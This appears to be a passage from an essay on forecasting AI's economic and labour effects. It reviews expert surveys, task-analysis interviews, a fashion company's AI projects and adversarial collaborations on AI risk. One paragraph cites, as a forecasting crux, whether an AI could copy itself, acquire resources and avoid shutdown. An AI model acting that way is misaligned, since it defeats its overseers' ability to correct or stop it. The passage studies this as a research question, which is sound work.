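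Respondents gave probabilities for three levels of AI capability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle nearly all of the freelance software jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. On average, economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%.

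They then forecast the economy both with no assumption about AI and under each scenario. The table gives each group's median forecast of annual US GDP growth, averaged over the five years before the date.

| Group | 2030, no assumption | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
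| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Karger and colleagues used a variance decomposition to find out where the variation in forecasts comes from. Variance measures how widely numbers spread around their average. The total variance equals the average variance within the scenarios plus the variance between the scenarios' averages, and each part splits into forecasters' own uncertainty and disagreement between forecasters.

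An invented example with four economists shows the arithmetic. Two of them give rapid progress a 10% chance and two give it 20%. In each pair, one expects growth of 2% without rapid progress and 3% with it, while the other expects 3% and 4%. Each is also unsure of the growth figure, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. The four parts of the variance are:

- uncertainty about growth within a scenario: 1.3² = 1.69
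- disagreement about growth within a scenario: 0.5² = 0.25, because each economist is half a point from the average
- uncertainty about which scenario will happen: the average of 0.1 × 0.9 and 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.125, times the squared growth difference of 1²
- disagreement about which scenario will happen: 0.05² × 1² = 0.0025

The real economists' forecasts for 2030 have a similar pattern:

| Source of variation | Invented example | Real economists |
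|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 81.7% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 12.1% | 16.1% |
| Uncertainty about the scenario | 6.0% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Karger and colleagues conclude that economists' growth forecasts differ mainly because economists disagree about the effects of capable AI, and hardly at all because they disagree about how capable it will be. The same holds for their forecasts of the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, where disagreement about effects accounts for 40% of the variation and disagreement about capability for 0.2%. In another survey, in February 2026, respondents gave rapid progress a higher probability but economic forecasts changed little, which is consistent with this conclusion.

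The sorting has a small flaw. Respondents gave full ranges only for the rapid scenario and for their overall forecast, so the calculation treats slow and moderate progress as a single scenario. Economists disagreed a lot about how likely those two were, and the middle half of their probabilities for slow progress ran from 17% to 60%. This is disagreement about capability, but the calculation counts the resulting differences in growth forecasts as disagreement about effects. By a rough estimate, correcting this would move only about two of the 16 percentage points. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that two people who assumed rapid progress may have imagined different AI systems.

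The value in the last row is small because the invented economists all expect rapid progress to add just one point to growth. Their estimates of the chance of rapid progress differ twofold, but this moves their growth forecasts by only a tenth of a point. If they expected rapid progress to add 15 points, their disagreement about its probability would contribute more than twice as much variance as their disagreement about growth within a scenario. The finding therefore depends on economists' shared belief that even very capable AI would have a modest effect by 2030. It wouldn't hold among people who expect explosive growth, who may be the ones Cunningham had in mind.

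### What Anthropic's staff expect

A survey from October 2026 seems to support Cunningham. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees mostly the same questions. According to a detailed Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the two groups judged today's AI similarly but had very different expectations for 2030.

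| | American adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of own working time AI could take over by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Say AI cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% | 59% |
| GDP growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

(The second row covers adults with jobs, and the third covers adults who use AI at work.)

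People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this relationship was about equally strong in both groups. Sacher and colleagues therefore think the groups share roughly the same view of the labour market but differ in what they expect of AI.

Anthropic calculated the growth figures by putting each person's answers into its own economic model; nobody in the survey forecast growth. The model gives 5.4% for American adults, but when Karger and colleagues asked members of the public directly, the median answer for 2030 was 2.4%. Even under rapid progress, no group's median for 2030 was above 3.7%. The two surveys had different samples and dates, and one figure is a five-year average, but these differences seem too small to explain the gap, so a large part of the high growth must come from the model.

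*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* finds that beliefs about time savings contribute most to the gap between 5.4% and 17.1%. These beliefs are also the least trustworthy answers, since in METR's first trial, developers who thought AI had saved them time had taken longer. Anthropic's staff may well save more time than most people, but if so, part of the gap reflects the kind of work they do, and a bookkeeper who saves less time isn't underestimating AI.

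The two studies can be partly reconciled. Karger and colleagues measured disagreement among economists, who mostly expect modest effects, while Sacher and colleagues compared the averages of two groups chosen for their different experience of AI. Economists can disagree mainly about effects even if Anthropic's staff and the public disagree mainly about capability. Predictions of time savings also involve both capability and effects. A person who expects AI to halve the time a task takes is predicting both what the AI can do and how much checking her employer will want.

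The existing data aren't enough to reconcile the remaining differences. Every answer in Anthropic's survey went through the same model, so the survey could reveal disagreements about how the economy works only on the topics it asked about. Karger and colleagues asked economists and AI experts to assume the same rapid AI progress. By 2050, the AI experts expected 5.3% growth and the economists 3.5%, so those groups do disagree about its effects. Asking Anthropic's staff for growth forecasts under the same scenarios would show whether they also disagree with the economists.

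### Where practitioners could help

Practitioners would probably add little to forecasts of what AI will be able to do. The specialist who doubted that AI could do creative mathematics knew the field well, and most of the AI researchers whom Owen interviewed in 2024 were too cautious about their own field. For standard questions, a panel may not need people. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best human ones, but that it is still unclear how well they handle conditional forecasts, such as what will happen to the economy if AI reaches a given level.

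The economists were most uncertain about AI's effects, and practitioners have information about those. The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that adoption would be slow and uneven, citing the history of electricity, cars and personal computers. A hospital manager can say something more specific, such as whether the hospital's malpractice insurance covers a scan that no doctor has read. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, also argues that people who predicted AI's capabilities well by extending trends have a worse record on politics, the economy and culture.

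Karger and colleagues asked each respondent to rank ten of 43 groups of occupations, such as sales workers and health professionals, by expected growth in employment. Economists' answers had no visible relationship to Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of exposure to AI, and assuming rapid AI progress hardly changed the rankings. The samples were small, and employment depends on much more than AI, but economists seem to have had little idea which jobs very capable AI would change most.

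A radiologist has no special knowledge of GDP, so a panel would have to ask her about something closer to her work. For example, if software can clear normal mammograms as accurately as a radiologist by 2028, what share will American clinics let it clear alone by 2030? AI specialists could estimate the chance that software reaches that accuracy by 2028, radiologists and clinic managers could estimate the share, and economists could estimate the effect on costs and hiring. Such questions would have answers within a few years, so researchers could score each group on the part it is supposed to know.

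A panel would need to include both executives and employees, and to collect their written reasons as well as their numbers. In *Firm Data on AI*, executives expect AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%. Executives know the hiring plans, but they use AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average, and employees may know better which tasks it can't do.

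The institute could cheaply test whether practitioners' knowledge improves forecasts. It could give a random half of its existing panel practitioners' short accounts of how a job works and what holds back change. It could then ask the whole panel the same questions about that job and compare the two halves' scores when the answers are known.

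## What makes joint research difficult

A panel can't read accounts of how a job works until someone collects them from the people who do it. Practitioners can't put everything they know into words, and some have good reasons to keep quiet. Researchers also need money and permission, and the AI systems they study keep changing while they work.

### Steps that experts leave out

AI developers ran into this problem with expert systems, the leading commercial form of AI in the 1980s. An expert system applied a long list of if-then rules, such as which infection to suspect when a patient has certain symptoms. A "knowledge engineer" got the rules by interviewing a specialist, then ran the program on test cases, showed the specialist its mistakes and revised the rules. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum (1977) counted acquiring this knowledge among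 the field's main technical problems. It became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck because it delayed the rest of the work. In 1986 the organisers of a workshop on the subject planned for about 40 specialists and received some 120 papers.

Language models learn from examples, so nobody has to write out such rules to build one. But a forecaster still needs some of the knowledge in words, because she can't predict whether a firm will drop a check if she doesn't know the check exists. Firms that set up AI agents have similar trouble. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations*, report that writing the software is now less of an obstacle in their projects than finding out how a business really handles its exceptions, which its staff have rarely written down. They base this on experience, not measurement, and several of them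 work for consultancies or technology firms.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) counted what three expert surgeons left out when they taught an emergency operation to open a patient's airway through the neck. Researchers filmed the lessons and compared them with a list of 46 steps, which they had drawn up with the help of three more surgeons. On average, the teachers left out 10 of the 14 pieces of clinical knowledge, 14 of the 27 actions and 3.6 of the 5 decisions. They explained how to perform fewer than 4 of the 27 actions, and only named the others they mentioned.

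The researchers then interviewed the same surgeons. When simply asked to describe the operation, they mentioned 20 of the 46 steps on average. Specific prompts raised this to 31, which still left out a third of the steps. If each surgeon missed a random third, three surgeons together would miss only about two steps. In practice they would probably miss more, because surgeons are likely to forget the same steps, the ones they all do without thinking. The list of 46 steps also came from interviews with surgeons, so a step that nobody mentioned doesn't count as an omission.

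Interviewing more people from one profession can't fill every gap, either. *Stepwise development of a simulation environment for operating room teams* analyses an operation in which a surgeon injects cement into a damaged vertebra. It identifies 21 sub-steps for surgeons, 20 for nurses and 22 for anaesthetists. Surgeons and nurses shared 18 sub-steps, but anaesthetists shared only 5 with either group. Even if surgeons recalled every step of their own work, a forecaster who spoke only to them would learn very little about the anaesthetist's.

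### Cognitive task analysis

The prompts in the airway study came from cognitive task analysis, a family of interview and observation methods for finding out what people notice and decide as they work. In *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, used cognitive task analysis to decide how much of three scientific jobs to give to AI. They interviewed 12 researchers who annotate genomes (work out where the genes are and what they do), 4 who grow protein crystals, and 8 curators who digitise collections of biological specimens.

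For the genome and crystal work, they took these steps:

1. Each expert described the workflow from start to finish in an individual interview.
2. The expert picked out the parts that were hard and explained why.
3. In a second, deeper round, the interviewer asked how the expert made the difficult decisions. The method for this round has the expert go back over real cases, because people recall more about a particular case than about their work in general.
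4. The researchers put each expert's answers into a table of the difficulties and of the information, knowledge and strategies the expert used to deal with them.
5. They merged the tables for each job.

Genome researchers, for example, usually find out what a gene does by looking for a close match in a database. The interviews showed that the difficulty starts when there is no match, and that the researchers would then like to search other sources, such as published papers. A one-line description of the task would probably not mention this.

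Irons and colleagues divided each job into three tasks and scored all nine on 18 criteria, including uncertainty, the consequences of mistakes, and reliance on knowledge that is hard to write down. The higher a task's total, the more it favoured close collaboration between a person and AI over full automation. Photographing specimens scored 16, well below the rest. Five tasks scored 24 to 30, which suggested that AI should advise while a person decides. Choosing follow-up conditions for a promising crystal and both main steps of genome annotation each scored 35, the highest total.

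Even with good interviews, scoring the tasks required judgement. Two researchers scored each task from the same tables, and about 20% of their scores were direct opposites, such as yes and no. Another 15% differed by one level. They settled the opposites by discussion and averaged the rest, so the totals look more certain than they were. Irons and colleagues also warn that the method concentrates on difficult decisions and may overlook dull work that would be easy to automate.

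By design, the criteria leave out what AI can do. Many of them rest on research into older automation, which followed fixed rules and worked poorly on tasks that required unwritten knowledge. The scores therefore summarize only the practitioners' side. Before using them, a forecaster would have to add test results for current models.

There is better evidence that such interviews help people learn. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* cites a meta-analysis in which teaching based on cognitive task analysis had an effect of 0.87 standard deviations. If test results follow a bell curve, the average trainee taught this way would outscore about 81% of the comparison group. This suggests the interviews bring out useful knowledge, although forecasters and trainees need different parts of it.

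### Two projects at a fashion company

Good interview technique doesn't help if the right people won't give up their time. In *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran compare two AI projects at a large New York fashion company that they call Weave. One of the three researchers followed the company's AI developers from October 2019 to December 2023, joining their meetings and some of their visits to stores. The developers reported to the chief operating officer and couldn't give orders to anyone in other departments.

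One project was about distributing stock. Weave sent about 5,000 products a week to about 180 stores, and ten employees called allocators decided how much went where. The allocators all reported to one manager, who told them to offer the developers times for interviews. The allocators worked in much the same way on the same software, and they all complained that its sales forecasts were poor. The developers built a better forecasting model and put its results on the screen the allocators already used. The model did well in a trial in the summer of 2021, and all the allocators had it by early 2022.

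In the other project, the same developers tried to help store managers plan staff shifts. Nobody could introduce them to all 180 managers, so they had to go through regional and district managers to reach each one. They chose nine store managers and reached five of them. Scheduling was a small part of a store manager's day. On one visit, the developers waited half an hour and saw only the assistant manager.

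The people they did reach disagreed about what a good schedule was. The finance department wanted to keep payroll below a set share of sales, and district managers wanted staffing to follow the number of visitors. Store managers cared most about giving their senior salespeople a full 40 hours to keep them motivated. The developers eventually chose finance's goal, mainly because the finance team had been the most involved. Their tool made no discernible difference in a test at 20 stores, and Weave dropped it in November 2023.

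Narayanan and colleagues blame the way the company organised the work, not the developers' technique. The developers used the same methods in both projects and had more experience by the second. Allocators controlled their own task, it was the core of their job, and they all did it alike, so a few interviews were enough. None of this was true of scheduling. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on two projects that the researchers picked because they turned out so differently. The scheduling tool might have failed even with everyone's full cooperation, because developers can check a sales forecast against past sales but have no correct schedule to check against.

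The scheduling interviews were more useful for forecasting than for developing the tool. It may take much less knowledge to predict that a tool will fail than to build one that works. Store managers were already supposed to use a spreadsheet from finance that limited staff hours. One admitted typing in numbers until it gave the answer they wanted, and another had scheduled 2,116 hours in a week when the limit was 1,814. Most of the developers therefore correctly expected stores to ignore the new tool.

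Narayanan and colleagues recommend giving developers some formal authority, or appointing go-betweens who have it. Weave didn't try either. Authority would probably get developers their meetings, but it has limits. Store managers who had to use the spreadsheet filled it in and then did as they liked.

### Reasons to keep quiet

The allocators at Weave willingly helped the developers and even suggested what to build. One said that with perfect sales forecasts "you wouldn't need us anymore", but that the company didn't have them. By December 2023 Weave employed about half as many allocators as before. In a footnote, Narayanan and colleagues link this drop to the new tool, whose forecasts needed much less human correction than the allocators had perhaps imagined.

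Earlier research found that experts hold back or obscure what they know when they fear that a new tool will replace them. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that people will cooperate if they expect a tool to improve the core of their job. That would explain why the allocators helped, but they seem to have misjudged the consequences, and colleagues who saw what happened have good reason to be more careful. Some employees at Anthropic's customers were already hiding how much time AI saved them.

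An outside researcher, unlike an employer's own developers, can leave out names, keep the recordings from management and promise not to train a model on the answers. These measures protect individual workers but not their occupation, because executives can read a published forecast that allocators' work is easy to automate. Promising anonymity may therefore persuade more workers to be interviewed without making them completely honest. Watching people work is a partial check, since it is harder to hide a method while using it than to leave it out of a description.

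### Access and cost

Senior professionals are expensive to survey. American radiologists earn $571,000 a year on average, or about $285 an hour for a 2,000-hour year. Paying 50 of them that rate to answer an eight-hour survey like Karger and colleagues' economic one would cost about $114,000. Offering less might attract mainly those with time to spare.

Grading AI's work takes even more of practitioners' time. GDPval needed 1,980 verdicts for each model, at more than an hour per verdict, which adds up to about a year of full-time work. Cheaper graders, such as survey workers or an AI model, are less certain to reach the verdicts a professional would.

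Confidentiality makes it harder to check the results. The researcher at Weave could read the developers' internal messages because the head of data science sponsored him, but the paper disguises the company, so other researchers can't visit it to ask the remaining allocators for their own account.

University researchers usually need an ethics board's approval before they study people at work. A recording of a nurse's screen also shows patients who never agreed to take part, so the board may ask for their consent or for software that hides their details. Wang and colleagues avoided most of these problems by recording freelancers doing tasks assigned for the study, but their recordings therefore lacked the interruptions and half-finished files of an ordinary workday.

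AI companies control much of the remaining evidence. The novices in the biology trial used models without the usual safety filters, and only the models' developers could allow that. Only Anthropic could combine its agents' logs with its hiring records. Outsiders can use public data, as Demirer and colleagues did with GitHub, but those records don't show how long an agent waited for a person. A company can also decide not to publish a result it dislikes. Published company studies could therefore be too favourable as a group, even if each one is honest, unless the researchers secure the right to publish before anyone knows the results.

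### Models that change during the study

Research on people is slow compared with the release of new models. Karger and colleagues kept their economic survey open from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026 and published their working paper on 31 March, which is quick for a paper of its size. But Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 came out while the survey was open, so an economist who answered in October and one who answered in February had seen different AI systems. Some of their disagreement may reflect only when they answered.

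Publication is often slow. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The report came out on 11 March 2024, eleven months after the work began, according to the announcement, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024). In between, Anthropic released Claude 2 and Claude 3, and Google released its first Gemini models.

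If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as Faisal reported, they grow almost threefold in the five and a half months that the economic survey took from start to publication, and about eightfold in eleven months. These delays don't include the time spent designing the studies. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, a guide for surgical researchers, allows about a month for workshops on the skills each step requires, and these only prepare the questions for the cognitive task analysis.

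The biology trial let participants switch to new models as they came out. This kept the study closer to the current technology, but its result describes a mixture of models. Studies of people's habits go out of date much more slowly. The surgeons in the airway study taught their lessons in 2010, and language models haven't changed what surgeons forget to mention. A team could finish the interviews and choose the tasks first, then run only the AI part when a new model appears. It would still need practitioners to grade the new results, so someone would have to pay them to stay available between releases.

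### Numbers that don't combine

Researchers who have collected everyone's judgements must also make sure they are about the same thing. Fortune (2026) describes five competing measures of AI's effect on jobs. Two use records of what people do with Claude or Microsoft's Copilot, one uses experts' ratings of what AI could do in theory, one has ChatGPT rate its own usefulness, and one counts mentions of AI skills in job advertisements. The theoretical measures are consistently higher than those based on use, because they don't account for whether anybody has adopted the AI or whether it is worth the cost. An average of all five would not measure anything in particular.

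People in the same company can have this problem too. At Weave, finance, district managers and store managers could all have agreed to rate a schedule from 1 to 10, but finance would have rated payroll costs, district managers staffing levels at busy times, and store managers the mood of the senior staff. Ambiguous task descriptions caused similar confusion in the OECD's pilots. Research that Narayanan and colleagues cite suggests that developers and other experts communicate better if they first agree on how to work together and what they want to achieve than if they try to reach the same understanding of the problem.

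Averaging can hide a disagreement even when everyone understands the question. By the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the median sceptic gave a 0.12% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 20%. The ordinary average of these figures is about 10%, while the geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer for very small probabilities, is about 1.5%. The first average is more than six times the second, and neither is close to what either group believes. A policymaker would learn more from the two original figures and the reasons for them.

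A single probability also doesn't show how much of it is guesswork. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. You know that one side has a star and that two don't, but you haven't seen the other three. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6, which CSET calls belief, and at most 4/6, which it calls plausibility. A claims handler could say that AI will settle at least 20% of her firm's claims next year, because it already settles that share, and that she can't rule out 70%.

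Reporting such a range is more honest than making up a midpoint of 45%, and it shows where more research would help, since someone could look at the other three sides. But a range is harder to score, because the Brier score needs one number and a forecaster who gives very wide ranges will almost never be wrong.

Researchers may be unable to score long-range forecasts for decades, and they can't wait until 2100 to learn whether the sceptics or the concerned group deserved more weight.

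### Agreeing on a test beforehand

Adversarial collaboration is a way for opponents to settle a dispute, or at least find out what they disagree about. They design a test together and agree on it before they know the result, often with a neutral moderator. This makes it harder for the losing side to object that the test was unfair.

*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) is based on surveys or interviews with 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. Most found these harder than ordinary collaborations, especially at the start, when they had to agree on methods. Serious personal conflicts were rare. The projects seldom produced a clear winner, and participants more often came away understanding when each side's theory holds. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". The researchers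 contacted 87 people, and nobody who had abandoned a project replied, so the results probably understate how hard the method is.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. Over eight weeks they read, debated online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

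Most participants would not live to see the main question answered, so they looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, while years without one would make the concerned group less worried.

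Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much the answer to a question should be expected to narrow the disagreement between the two sides. Each participant estimated the chance of the METR finding and the risk of catastrophe with and without it. For a typical pair of opponents, the expected gap between their risk estimates shrank from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of only about 5%, even though this was one of the best questions the researchers found.

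The debate changed the two groups' forecasts little. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the growing attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release rather than to the sceptics' arguments. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why the forecasts moved so little.

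The project was more successful at identifying what the two groups disagreed about, which was mostly how fast things would happen and how well society would respond. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Their estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years were also fairly close, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. But when asked by what year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median sceptic answered 2450 and the median concerned participant 2045.

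It may be possible to find this out with less effort. *Why They Disagree* (2025) used an algorithm to compare arguments about AI risk from podcast interviews. It also concluded that the two sides differ mainly in their forecasts and their views of cause and effect, not in their moral values. But podcast guests don't say how much a particular finding would change their estimates, so the interviews can't replace the search for cruxes.

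*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes a dispute in psychology that ended differently. The opponents disagreed about how much members of a minority stand out. With help from AI, they designed two experiments and registered the plans in advance. After the results, the two sides' confidence in their theories moved closer together. Their subject was narrower than the future of humanity, and unlike the AI-risk participants, they had results to look at by the end.

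Many disagreements about AI at work could be tested within a few weeks. Suppose an AI specialist expects a drafting tool to halve the time a radiologist spends on reports, and the radiologist expects it to save nothing because she will have to check every line. They could write down their predictions and agree on which scans to use, who will time the work and what counts as a missed error. Her department could then run the test. If the specialist's prediction was wrong, he might reply that a newer model would do better, so they would also need to agree beforehand on whether to repeat the test when one came out.
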